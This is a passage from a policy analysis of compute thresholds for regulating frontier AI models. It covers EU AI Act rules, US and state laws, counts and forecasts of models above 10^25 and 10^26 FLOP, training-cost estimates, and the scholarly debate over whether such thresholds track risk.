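The order did not last long enough to show what the reports would have achieved. Judging that would require knowing whether a developer disclosed a run above 10^26 in advance, whether officials learned anything new from its test results, and what they did about it. The order ended after Grok-3's pre-training but before its release, so even if xAI reported its plans, the order no longer required it to send the government the results of its final safety tests.

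The gap between the threshold and existing models was intentional, which explains why the order did not cover GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it does not mean that officials had no need for information about them. Throughout the time the order was in force, companies could release the best general-purpose models in the world without crossing 10^26, and the government relied largely on the companies' cooperation to test those models. By October 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, had signed voluntary testing agreements with leading developers and completed testing of one new model before its release, according to the Commerce Department.

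Federal policy has since moved further towards voluntary testing. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on models' cyber capabilities that asks companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before full public release, according to Burg and Worcester's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (2026).

### 10^26 in state law

The 10^26 threshold stayed in use after the federal order ended because state lawmakers had copied it. California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, combined it with a cost threshold of $100 million. The bill would have required developers of models above both thresholds to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors.

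The bill also specified when a fine-tuned model would count as a new one, which the federal order had left open. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, explains that a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a new covered model. With less fine-tuning, it would have been a "derivative" of the original, so a company that made small changes to someone else's model would not have become the developer of a new one.

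The cost condition would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. With 8-bit numbers, the cost falls to about $70 million, so the bill would not have covered a model just above the compute threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later, he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which uses the same compute threshold but concentrates on transparency. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

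| State law | Who is covered | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents; larger companies must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
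| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the same revenue test | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. This is closer to the EU's cumulative total than to Biden's order, which gave only a figure. The law covers a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26, so, as under the federal order, it can apply before there is a model to release.

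The category was no longer empty when SB 53 took effect. By Epoch's estimates, xAI was above the threshold and Anthropic probably was too. OpenAI, Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test. Few developers publish their compute totals, so outsiders cannot always tell whether a company passes the compute test, and the law relies on companies to know their own figures.

### How many models are above 10^26 now?

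Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of models above such thresholds would rise quickly. It estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from developers' spending on hardware, the operations that hardware performs per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as in earlier years, and counted how many models exceeded a given threshold.

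In the median scenario, existing trends continue, with compute for the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year, and about ten models exceed 10^26 by 2026. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030 and many more developers stay close to the frontier.

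| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

These figures cover only publicly known models that Epoch considers notable, for example because they are highly cited or widely used. They count each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, make one entry. A regulator that treated every substantially changed version as a new model would count more models.

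Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 had two models estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, and one of those estimates was speculative. By July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That makes three models with a public estimate above the threshold, far fewer than the median projection of about 30 by the start of 2027.

Missing information certainly explains part of the difference. Developers have become no more willing to publish their training compute, and benchmark scores do little to help estimate it for reasoning models, so a model can be well above 10^26 without appearing in any count. The true number in late 2026 is therefore probably higher than three, perhaps much higher.

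The projection may also have been too high. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3's level, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 by July 2026, eight times the estimate for Grok 4. Some developers also found ways to improve their models without a larger run. Epoch concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5. If Epoch's mid-2025 estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship model, was still below the threshold that US officials had expected the next generation to cross.

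## Does the EU threshold capture too many models?

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model estimated to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from 12 developers. Nobody seems to have published a full count since, but the number has almost certainly grown.

Whether 33 models is too many depends on what the threshold is for. The Commission says the threshold should single out the most advanced models. By that standard, it was already too low in mid-2025. The largest training run on Epoch's list was 46 times the threshold, while six of the models were at most 20% above it. The threshold looks better as a way to limit the number of companies with extra duties, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of the 33 models.

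### The count from 2023 to 2026

Sorting Epoch AI's list by release date gives a rough history:

| Date | Models above 10^25 so far | Examples of additions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 | GPT-4 |
| End of 2023 | 4 | GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| End of July 2024 | about 15 | Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B |
| End of 2024 | about 21 | Grok-2, o1, Veo 2 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 |

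In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only one model available in the EU that had officially crossed the threshold, Inflection-2. The other models were added to the count only after outsiders had estimated their training compute.

Epoch reviewed the releases of seven companies, including Microsoft and ByteDance, known to have enough hardware for such large training runs. To find models from other developers, it searched benchmark leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above the threshold, and it checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing model of this size. The search could only find publicly known models.

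The total of 33 could be too high or too low. Epoch had no compute figure for eight of the models, and six others have estimates between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small error could put them below the threshold. Epoch also listed 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. If all 22 were above it, the total would be 55.

In late November 2026, Epoch's list still contained 33 models, none released after mid-2025. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) had written in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

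Hardly any of the 33 models has to meet the EU's duties yet, because the grace period for older models runs until August 2027. Most of the models that already have to comply are newer ones that are not on the list. The best public count is therefore a poor estimate of how many models the Commission was supervising in late 2026.

### Developers and variants

News reports tend to name only the best-known developers. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), for example, mentioned Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. Those five made 23 of the 33 models on Epoch's list, and seven other developers made the rest.

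| Country | Developers (number of models) | Total models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Meta (2), xAI (2), Inflection AI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 |
| China | Zhipu AI (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
| France | Mistral AI (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

Fewer models may count separately under the AI Act than on Epoch's list. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's life. Epoch's list does not count fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, but it has separate entries for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which OpenAI probably built on other models. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, the two would count as one model under the guidelines.

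The list also includes three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. The guidelines' rule of thumb for general-purpose models covers text-to-video models because they can produce a wide range of visual content. These three are probably within the Act's scope, although the Commission would still consider whether each could perform a wide range of tasks.

#### The one-third rule

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission assumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

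To reach a third of the original training compute, a company modifying Llama 3.1 405B would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold itself. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion, but expects their number to grow as companies use more compute to modify models.

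The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed limit would therefore cover slight changes to large models but not thorough changes to small ones.

Some companies can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original developer used. If the original model is one with systemic risk, their limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any model above the threshold, this fallback is stricter than the normal rule. For a model with GPT-4o's estimated compute, the fallback limit is about a quarter of the one that would apply if OpenAI published the figure.

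A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the upper-tier duties, because the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A company that stays below the limit does not become the model's provider, so thousands of companies can fine-tune the same large model without adding to the number of regulated models.

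An earlier draft of the guidelines would have included more of these companies. According to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, a modified model could have entered the upper tier if the original and the modification together used more than 10^25 of compute. A small company could then have crossed the threshold by slightly changing a model just below it. The one-third rule in the final guidelines largely removes this problem.

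### Forecasts to 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast for the EU threshold. It estimates that developers will have released 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the estimate is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

Their method has three steps:

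1. They project the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold growth and the historical rate of 6.3-fold for training compute, with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. They assume that developers use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
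3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

The third step also requires an assumption about how much of the year's training compute goes to the largest model. Kumar and Manning let this share vary between 5% and 50%. They treat lower values as more likely because they expect more developers to train models at the largest scale.

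They also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run, covering all models within a factor of ten of that run's compute. The median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models would meet such a threshold each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. That number stays almost constant, while the number of models above a fixed threshold rises faster each year.

A simplified version of their model explains the difference. In the historical data, groups of models ten times as large receive about ten times as much compute in total. If this relationship holds exactly, the number of models released in a year above any threshold is approximately

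number of models ≈ ln(largest run ÷ threshold) ÷ share of compute used by the largest run

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, ln(10) is about 2.3. If the largest run uses 15% of the year's training compute, this gives about 15 models, however large the runs become. With a fixed threshold of 10^25, the result depends on their size. A largest run of 10^27 gives about 31 models a year, and one of 10^28 gives about 46.

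An estimate based on the largest training run that Epoch knew of in July 2026, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, gives about 26 new models a year above the EU threshold. At that rate, about 40 models would have been added to Epoch's 33 by the end of 2026. This rough estimate is no substitute for a count, but it makes Bertuzzi's "tens of models" plausible.

Kumar and Manning warn that the number of regulated models could differ from their forecast. The forecast could be too high because it includes models that developers offer only outside the EU, and because the rules might discourage some developers from releasing large models in the EU. It could also be too low, especially once 10^25 is far below the largest training runs, because it relies on a database of notable models that misses many smaller ones. They also left out companies that modify existing models, though the one-third rule, which the Commission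 published three months later, makes that omission less important.

The estimates also depend on continued rapid growth in compute. If the largest training runs grow more slowly, the number of models above a fixed threshold will rise more slowly. But that number can fall only if older models leave the market, since a model's training compute does not shrink.

### How much does it cost to cross the threshold?

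One argument for compute thresholds is that they concentrate regulation on developers with a lot of money. Jack Clark's March 2024 cost calculation suggests that 10^25 does this much less well than 10^26. Clark estimated that training with 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, or $10 million with a 50% allowance for failed runs. For 10^26 FLOP, the figures are $69 million and $104 million.

Clark thought very few US companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected when drafting the law. He was right about the systems. In December 2023, experts had expected the threshold to include only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models. The evidence on companies is more mixed, since 12 developers is more than the "handful" the Commission has mentioned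 but still not many.

The Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, several times Clark's $7 million. The choice of chips and number format can account for much of this difference. The first and third rows of the following table use Clark's assumptions. The second row replaces 8-bit with 16-bit numbers, and the fourth uses the utilisation reported in the GPT-4 leak.

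| Chip and number format | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | $2.00 | $7 million | $69 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | $2.00 | $14 million | $140 million |
| A100, 16-bit | 60% | $0.80 | $12 million | $119 million |
| A100, 16-bit | 34% | $0.80 | $21 million | $210 million |

With Clark's allowance for failures, 10^25 FLOP costs between $10 million and $31 million. The Commission's figure is therefore reasonable for a developer using 16-bit numbers or the older A100 chips, which were still common when the negotiators chose the threshold. It would be too high for a well-run project that used 8-bit numbers on H100s. Including salaries and earlier experiments would raise the estimated cost.

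The limited cost information that developers have revealed fits the lower half of this range. Anthropic's chief executive said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a "few $10M's". If that means $30 million to $50 million, Epoch AI's compute estimate for the model implies a cost of about $8 million to $14 million per 10^25 FLOP.

These costs fall as chips improve, so more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold each year. The EU threshold still excludes small developers, because $10 million is far more than most university groups and young start-ups can afford. But by 2024, the upper tier was no longer limited to the few richest companies.

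### The case for a higher threshold

The most prominent technical recommendation to raise the threshold comes from Erben and colleagues, who proposed 10^26 in a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They think 10^25 would capture too many models, including models of earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number they could evaluate thoroughly. External experts wrote the study, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

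Their concern about capacity has become more concrete since then. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit enforcing the rules had 36 staff, roughly one for each model on Epoch's 2025 list. If the number of models reaches the median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, each person would be responsible for four or five, unless the unit grows. Providers carry out the required evaluations themselves, but the unit has to be able to check them.

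On Epoch's 2025 figures, the study's recommended threshold does not match its target number of models well. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. Even if all eight models without an estimate were also above it, the total would only just reach ten. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have come closer to the target, capturing 11 models plus any of those eight that exceeded it.

A fixed threshold of 10^26 would also soon capture more than 10 to 20 models. Epoch AI's median projection rises from about ten models above that threshold at the start of 2026 to about 30 at the start of 2027. A similar number exceeded 10^25 in mid-2025, so raising the threshold tenfold would give the Commission only about a year and a half. Epoch AI concludes that regulators using such thresholds must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

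Erben and colleagues therefore also suggest two ways to update the threshold. The authorities could review it twice a year, considering the number of models captured, recent gains in capabilities and better algorithms. They could also tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. In mid-2025 this would have been about 4.6 × 10^25, less than half the fixed figure the study recommends.

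Kumar and Manning's forecast of 14 to 16 models a year makes it attractive to tie the threshold to the size of the largest training run. But a developer planning a run would not know what the threshold would be when the run ended, since a competitor might finish a larger one first. The Commission would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers increasingly keep secret. Notifications could give it this figure for models intended for the EU market, but other developers would then have to rely on a figure they could not check.

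The unsigned lobbying submission also asked for 10^26. It argued that the current figure was too blunt and would bring in less capable models than lawmakers had intended. It called on the Commission to raise the threshold by delegated act, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. That date was hardly realistic, because the submission responded to a consultation that ended on 22 May, and the Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object to such an act. Both would have had to waive most of that period.

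The submission's other main request was an optional capability test as an alternative to compute. It acknowledged that benchmarks did not yet offer legal certainty, because models quickly reach the maximum scores and new benchmarks replace the old ones. It also asked that providers stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Together with a threshold of 10^26, that change would have taken even more models out of the upper tier.

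### The case for keeping 10^25

A threshold of 10^26 could miss some of the best models. Epoch's estimates suggest that GPT-5, for example, used less compute than that, so the presumption would not have applied to it. The model would still have belonged in the upper tier because of its capabilities, but the Commission could not have relied on the compute figure to put it there.

The total burden depends more on the number of companies than on the number of models, because companies can share work between models. The European Commission accepts that a provider can use one copyright policy and some of the same risk measures for all its models. Evaluations have to be more specific to each model, but OpenAI's eighth model on the list should still take less work to manage than its first.

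#### Can providers rebut the presumption?

The right to rebut the presumption could reduce the number of models in the upper tier without a change to the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced models at the time of notification, using benchmark results or, before training is complete, forecasts of those results. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

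These rules favour the models that critics most want to exclude. The most advanced models keep improving, so a provider that trains a mediocre model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 should be able to show that the model is well behind them. This would be much harder for a provider whose model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The procedure is still demanding for the provider, which must produce the evidence and make arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made a model with high-impact capabilities safe, because the Commission regards those safeguards as part of managing a risk that still exists. The provider must also comply with the upper-tier duties while it waits for a decision. If it wins, it must notify the Commission again when the relevant facts change substantially.

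The Act allows successful rebuttals only "exceptionally". That made sense when nearly every model above 10^25 was among the most advanced. If most models above the threshold are well behind the leaders by 2028, correctly applying the Act's definition would make successful rebuttals normal. The Commission would then have to examine the arguments for many models that a higher threshold would have excluded automatically.

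#### Are older models still risky?

One reason not to raise the threshold is that a model does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. If it can help someone carry out a cyberattack, it can still do so a year later, when more people may have access to it.

Erben and colleagues point out that risk can also fall over time, because people may learn to defend themselves against what a model can do, sometimes with the help of other models. For example, software companies can use a newer model to find and fix the flaws that an older one can exploit. How much this protects society is an empirical question, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have a poor understanding of how capabilities relate to systemic risk.

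The legal text gives only limited support to this argument for keeping 10^25. Its standard for high-impact capabilities rises as models improve, so an older model can be dangerous without meeting it. The Commission can still designate such a model if its impact is equivalent to that of models that meet the standard, for example because it has very many users.

Erben and colleagues write that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to include a broader range of models with possible systemic effects. They prefer 10^26 because their aim is narrower: to supervise a small group at the frontier. Lawmakers wrote that narrower aim into the Act's definition, so the case for a higher threshold is stronger under the current Act, at least for models trained with far less compute than the largest runs.

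### Where does the Commission stand?

The Commission has accepted that the threshold will have to change but has not said when or in which direction. In spring 2025, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that "large numbers of models" had probably crossed it. He also said the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, but DeepSeek's efficiency is a reason to lower it. Regnier said the threshold "should be adjusted over time" and supplemented with benchmarks, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*.

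The firm thought raising the threshold would fit the Commission's wider effort to cut red tape. But the July 2025 guidelines kept the threshold at 10^25 and only described the Commission's power to amend it.

In early February 2026, an internal Commission note seen by MLex listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for implementing the Act, according to LexisNexis' summary of MLex's report, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission gave lower priority to further criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether this meant postponing them beyond 2026. Until it adopts such criteria, compute remains the only general measure that triggers a provider's duty to notify, apart from the one-third rule for modified models.

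Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one, according to Bertuzzi. He called the issue an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies. The July 2026 amendments left the figure at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it by delegated act since.

By November, the Commission was publicly focusing on enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office also briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work and developments in AI capabilities. Uuk's account of these meetings does not mention a new threshold.

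The Commission should know much better than outsiders how many models are above 10^25. Providers have to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and their notifications must state it to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it. There seems to be no public record of how many notifications the Commission has received, whether any provider has rebutted the presumption, or which models are on the list the Act requires it to publish.

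Even the Commission's count depends on what providers declare. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other organisations asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring each provider to submit two compute estimates, one based on its hardware and the other on the model's size and training data. A large difference between the two would prompt questions, as would unusually good performance for the declared compute.

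## Were the lines drawn from evidence of danger or from the size of existing models?

Both governments chose thresholds that fit the size of the leading models of 2023. The US threshold was above the training compute of all of them, and the EU threshold was just below that of GPT-4. Neither government published evidence that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Researchers could not have supplied such evidence, because they could not predict which abilities a model would gain from a given amount of compute.

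A threshold chosen this way can still help a government decide which models to examine, but it does not show which models are dangerous. It also misses a growing number of capable models as developers learn to train them with less compute.

### The calibration critique

Both thresholds were based on how much compute developers had used by 2023, not on a finding about harm. US officials wanted a threshold above current models, and EU negotiators chose 10^25 because it was the only power of ten that included GPT-4 without its weaker rivals. If the largest model had used a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, the same reasoning would probably have led US officials to choose 10^25 and EU negotiators 10^24, even though the compute needed to train a model that could help someone build a weapon would have been the same.

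Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, wrote that such numbers "have no basis in outcomes or technical reality". Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no government had explained why it chose its number over a smaller or larger one. She accepted that some harms grow with model size. For example, larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more of their training data, which can leak private information. But these effects already appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 operations.

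The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so the comparison with existing models is part of the law. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving standard, because lawmakers would have named a date if they had meant the most advanced models of 2023. The Act therefore assumes, without measuring the danger, that the leading models are the most likely to pose systemic risks. This assumption is plausible, since a leading model may have abilities that no earlier model had and that nobody has learned to handle.

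### What each threshold implies about GPT-4

A threshold can be above, at or below the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. Heim and Koessler gave a range of compute for each position in mid-2024 and discussed the reasons for choosing each one.

| Position of the threshold | Compute in mid-2024 (FLOP) | Implied view of existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | No existing model is worrying, but the next ones might be |
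| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | GPT-4 and its closest rivals already deserve scrutiny |
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | Even weaker models might have dangerous abilities that testers have missed |

They argue that a regulator should choose 10^26 only if it believes that no current model has worrying capabilities, even after fine-tuning and other improvements. It should choose 10^25 if it has concluded that models like GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and the products built on them, should be regulated.

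This partly answers the critique. A regulator can place a threshold above or below GPT-4 without a theory of how risk grows with compute, as long as it knows enough about GPT-4 to decide whether models of that kind deserve attention.

However, the same view of GPT-4 can lead to either figure. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety margin of about a factor of ten, because developers may later find ways to get more out of a model trained with the same compute. With this margin, a regulator that considered all models up to 10^26 harmless with current techniques would set the threshold at 10^25.

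#### What the tests of GPT-4 supported

The evidence from 2023 and 2024 did not clearly favour either position. According to Heim and Koessler, frontier models arguably showed warning signs of some dangerous capabilities, although some developers reported that their own models had none. Governments might want to check such reports themselves, which is a reason for the thresholds to cover existing models.

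Biological weapons were the most discussed danger. In January 2024, OpenAI published an experiment in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest only the internet. The answers of those with GPT-4 were more accurate by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

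GPT-4 did better at hacking. In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that a GPT-4 agent had exploited 13 of 15 known software flaws when given their published descriptions, but only one without them.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, took the biological evidence as support for a threshold set at the scale of the largest models. It argued that GPT-4 could not design bioweapons but later models might, so regulators should watch the models trained with the most compute. Gupta and colleagues thought that some of the largest existing models were already good enough for harmful uses, and questioned a US threshold that excluded them all.

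For someone worried mainly about biological weapons, the evidence fitted 10^26 fairly well. But the case for exempting models below that threshold was weaker than it seemed, because testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. A different prompt or better tools may reveal it. Anyone worried about cyberattacks already had good reason to examine GPT-4 more closely, and so to prefer 10^25.

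Both experiments appeared after officials had chosen the thresholds. Officials could have known about the tests OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, but there is no public sign that they derived either threshold from those tests.

### Hooker's objections and the case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler responded to Hooker's essay within weeks. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk but argued that it makes a good first filter. It can pick out a small group of models for closer examination and exempt the many more that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. In their view, tests of the selected models should then determine which precautions their developers must take.

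#### Smaller models that beat larger ones

Hooker's main objection is that the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. In her analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in about two years. Hooker attributes such gains to better data, improved training methods and new architectures. For example, developers remove duplicates from the training data or train a small model on the answers of a larger one.

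One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily beats Falcon 180B, a model with more than 22 times as many parameters. The difference in training compute is much smaller. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and Gupta and colleagues list Falcon 180B at 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as much. Both models are well below the EU threshold. The example shows that compute doesn't reliably predict which of two models is better, but it doesn't show that small models had caught up with the leaders. *Transformer* pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

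Gupta and colleagues cite UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters that outscored Google's 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, 81.7 to 73.4, on a test of outlining objects in images. But UniLSeg is specialised, and the EU threshold applies only to general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler would leave dangerous specialised models partly to other rules.

Heim and Koessler also doubt that developers can easily evade a compute threshold. A company that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, which is probably less dangerous too. Better methods reduce the compute needed, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion.

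If the threshold is only a first filter, the second stage can exempt mediocre models above it. Capable models below the threshold are a bigger problem, because they never reach the second stage unless the regulator has another way to find them.

#### Abilities that nobody can predict

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Hooker argues that they are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do. Performance at writing code has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have developed erratically. Researchers also often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models. She concludes that regulators cannot know whether they have chosen the right threshold. They risk setting one so high that it is "decorative" or so low that they must examine too many models.

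Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that regulators should base only fairly light or reversible duties on a crude measure, and base stricter duties on more precise ones.

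Regulators in other fields already use size thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, though no one thinks a platform becomes dangerous at exactly that size.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which Koessler co-wrote, says more explicitly that governments should not use compute to decide whether a company may go ahead with a risky activity. The US order easily met this standard because it only required reports. The EU's duties to reduce risks and protect models against theft are harder to reconcile with it. Heim and Koessler suggested that the code of practice should base the required precautions on evaluation results.

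Hooker also points out that safety training can make one model much less dangerous than another trained with the same compute, but a compute threshold treats them alike. This is acceptable for a first filter, because the evaluations that follow can reveal the difference.

#### The missing justification

The first-filter argument explains why a government might use compute, but not why it should set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler themselves call the level of the threshold a key question and stress how uncertain the risks are. Hooker's criticism stands on this point. She wanted governments to name the risks they had in mind, commission technical reports from a range of experts and publish their reasons.

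Heim and Koessler also accused her of describing the existing rules inaccurately. The charge has some merit. She recommends an index of several measures instead of compute alone, but the AI Act already lets the Commission consider seven criteria, including compute.

Hooker also proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. She suggests examining the top 5–10% of models on such an index, and compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income. The regulator would get a predictable number of models each year and would not have to keep revising a figure.

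Her proposal would keep the threshold up to date, but a percentile depends on existing models even more than 10^25 does, and it isn't tied to any particular level of harm. The top tenth of models would face scrutiny even if no model released that year were dangerous, and if a third were dangerous, most of those would escape it.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a much stronger example for Hooker's case in December 2024, after both papers had appeared. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

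6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold, a thirtieth of the US threshold and less than a tenth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

DeepSeek nevertheless reported that V3 correctly answered 59.1% of GPQA-diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, which are both above the EU threshold, scored 51.1% and 49.9% in the same comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than all three, at 65.0%. The EU's presumption therefore left out a model that did better on this test than two of the models it covered.

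A broader definition of training compute would probably not bring the total to 10^25. If later training made up a fifth of the total, as it reportedly did for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, the total would rise to only 4.1 × 10^24. It would reach 10^25 only if other steps that count, such as generating private synthetic data, used twice as much compute as pre-training.

Part of the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B comes from their designs. Llama uses all of its parameters for every token, which is simpler but takes more compute. The two models were released only five months apart, so the normal pace of progress doesn't explain the whole difference. But Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and DeepSeek-V3 shows that a single efficient developer can be well ahead of the trend.

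Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds encourage developers to be efficient, because using less compute lets them avoid regulation. But DeepSeek had stronger reasons to save compute. US export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and compute is expensive for any company.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens over time

#### Algorithmic efficiency
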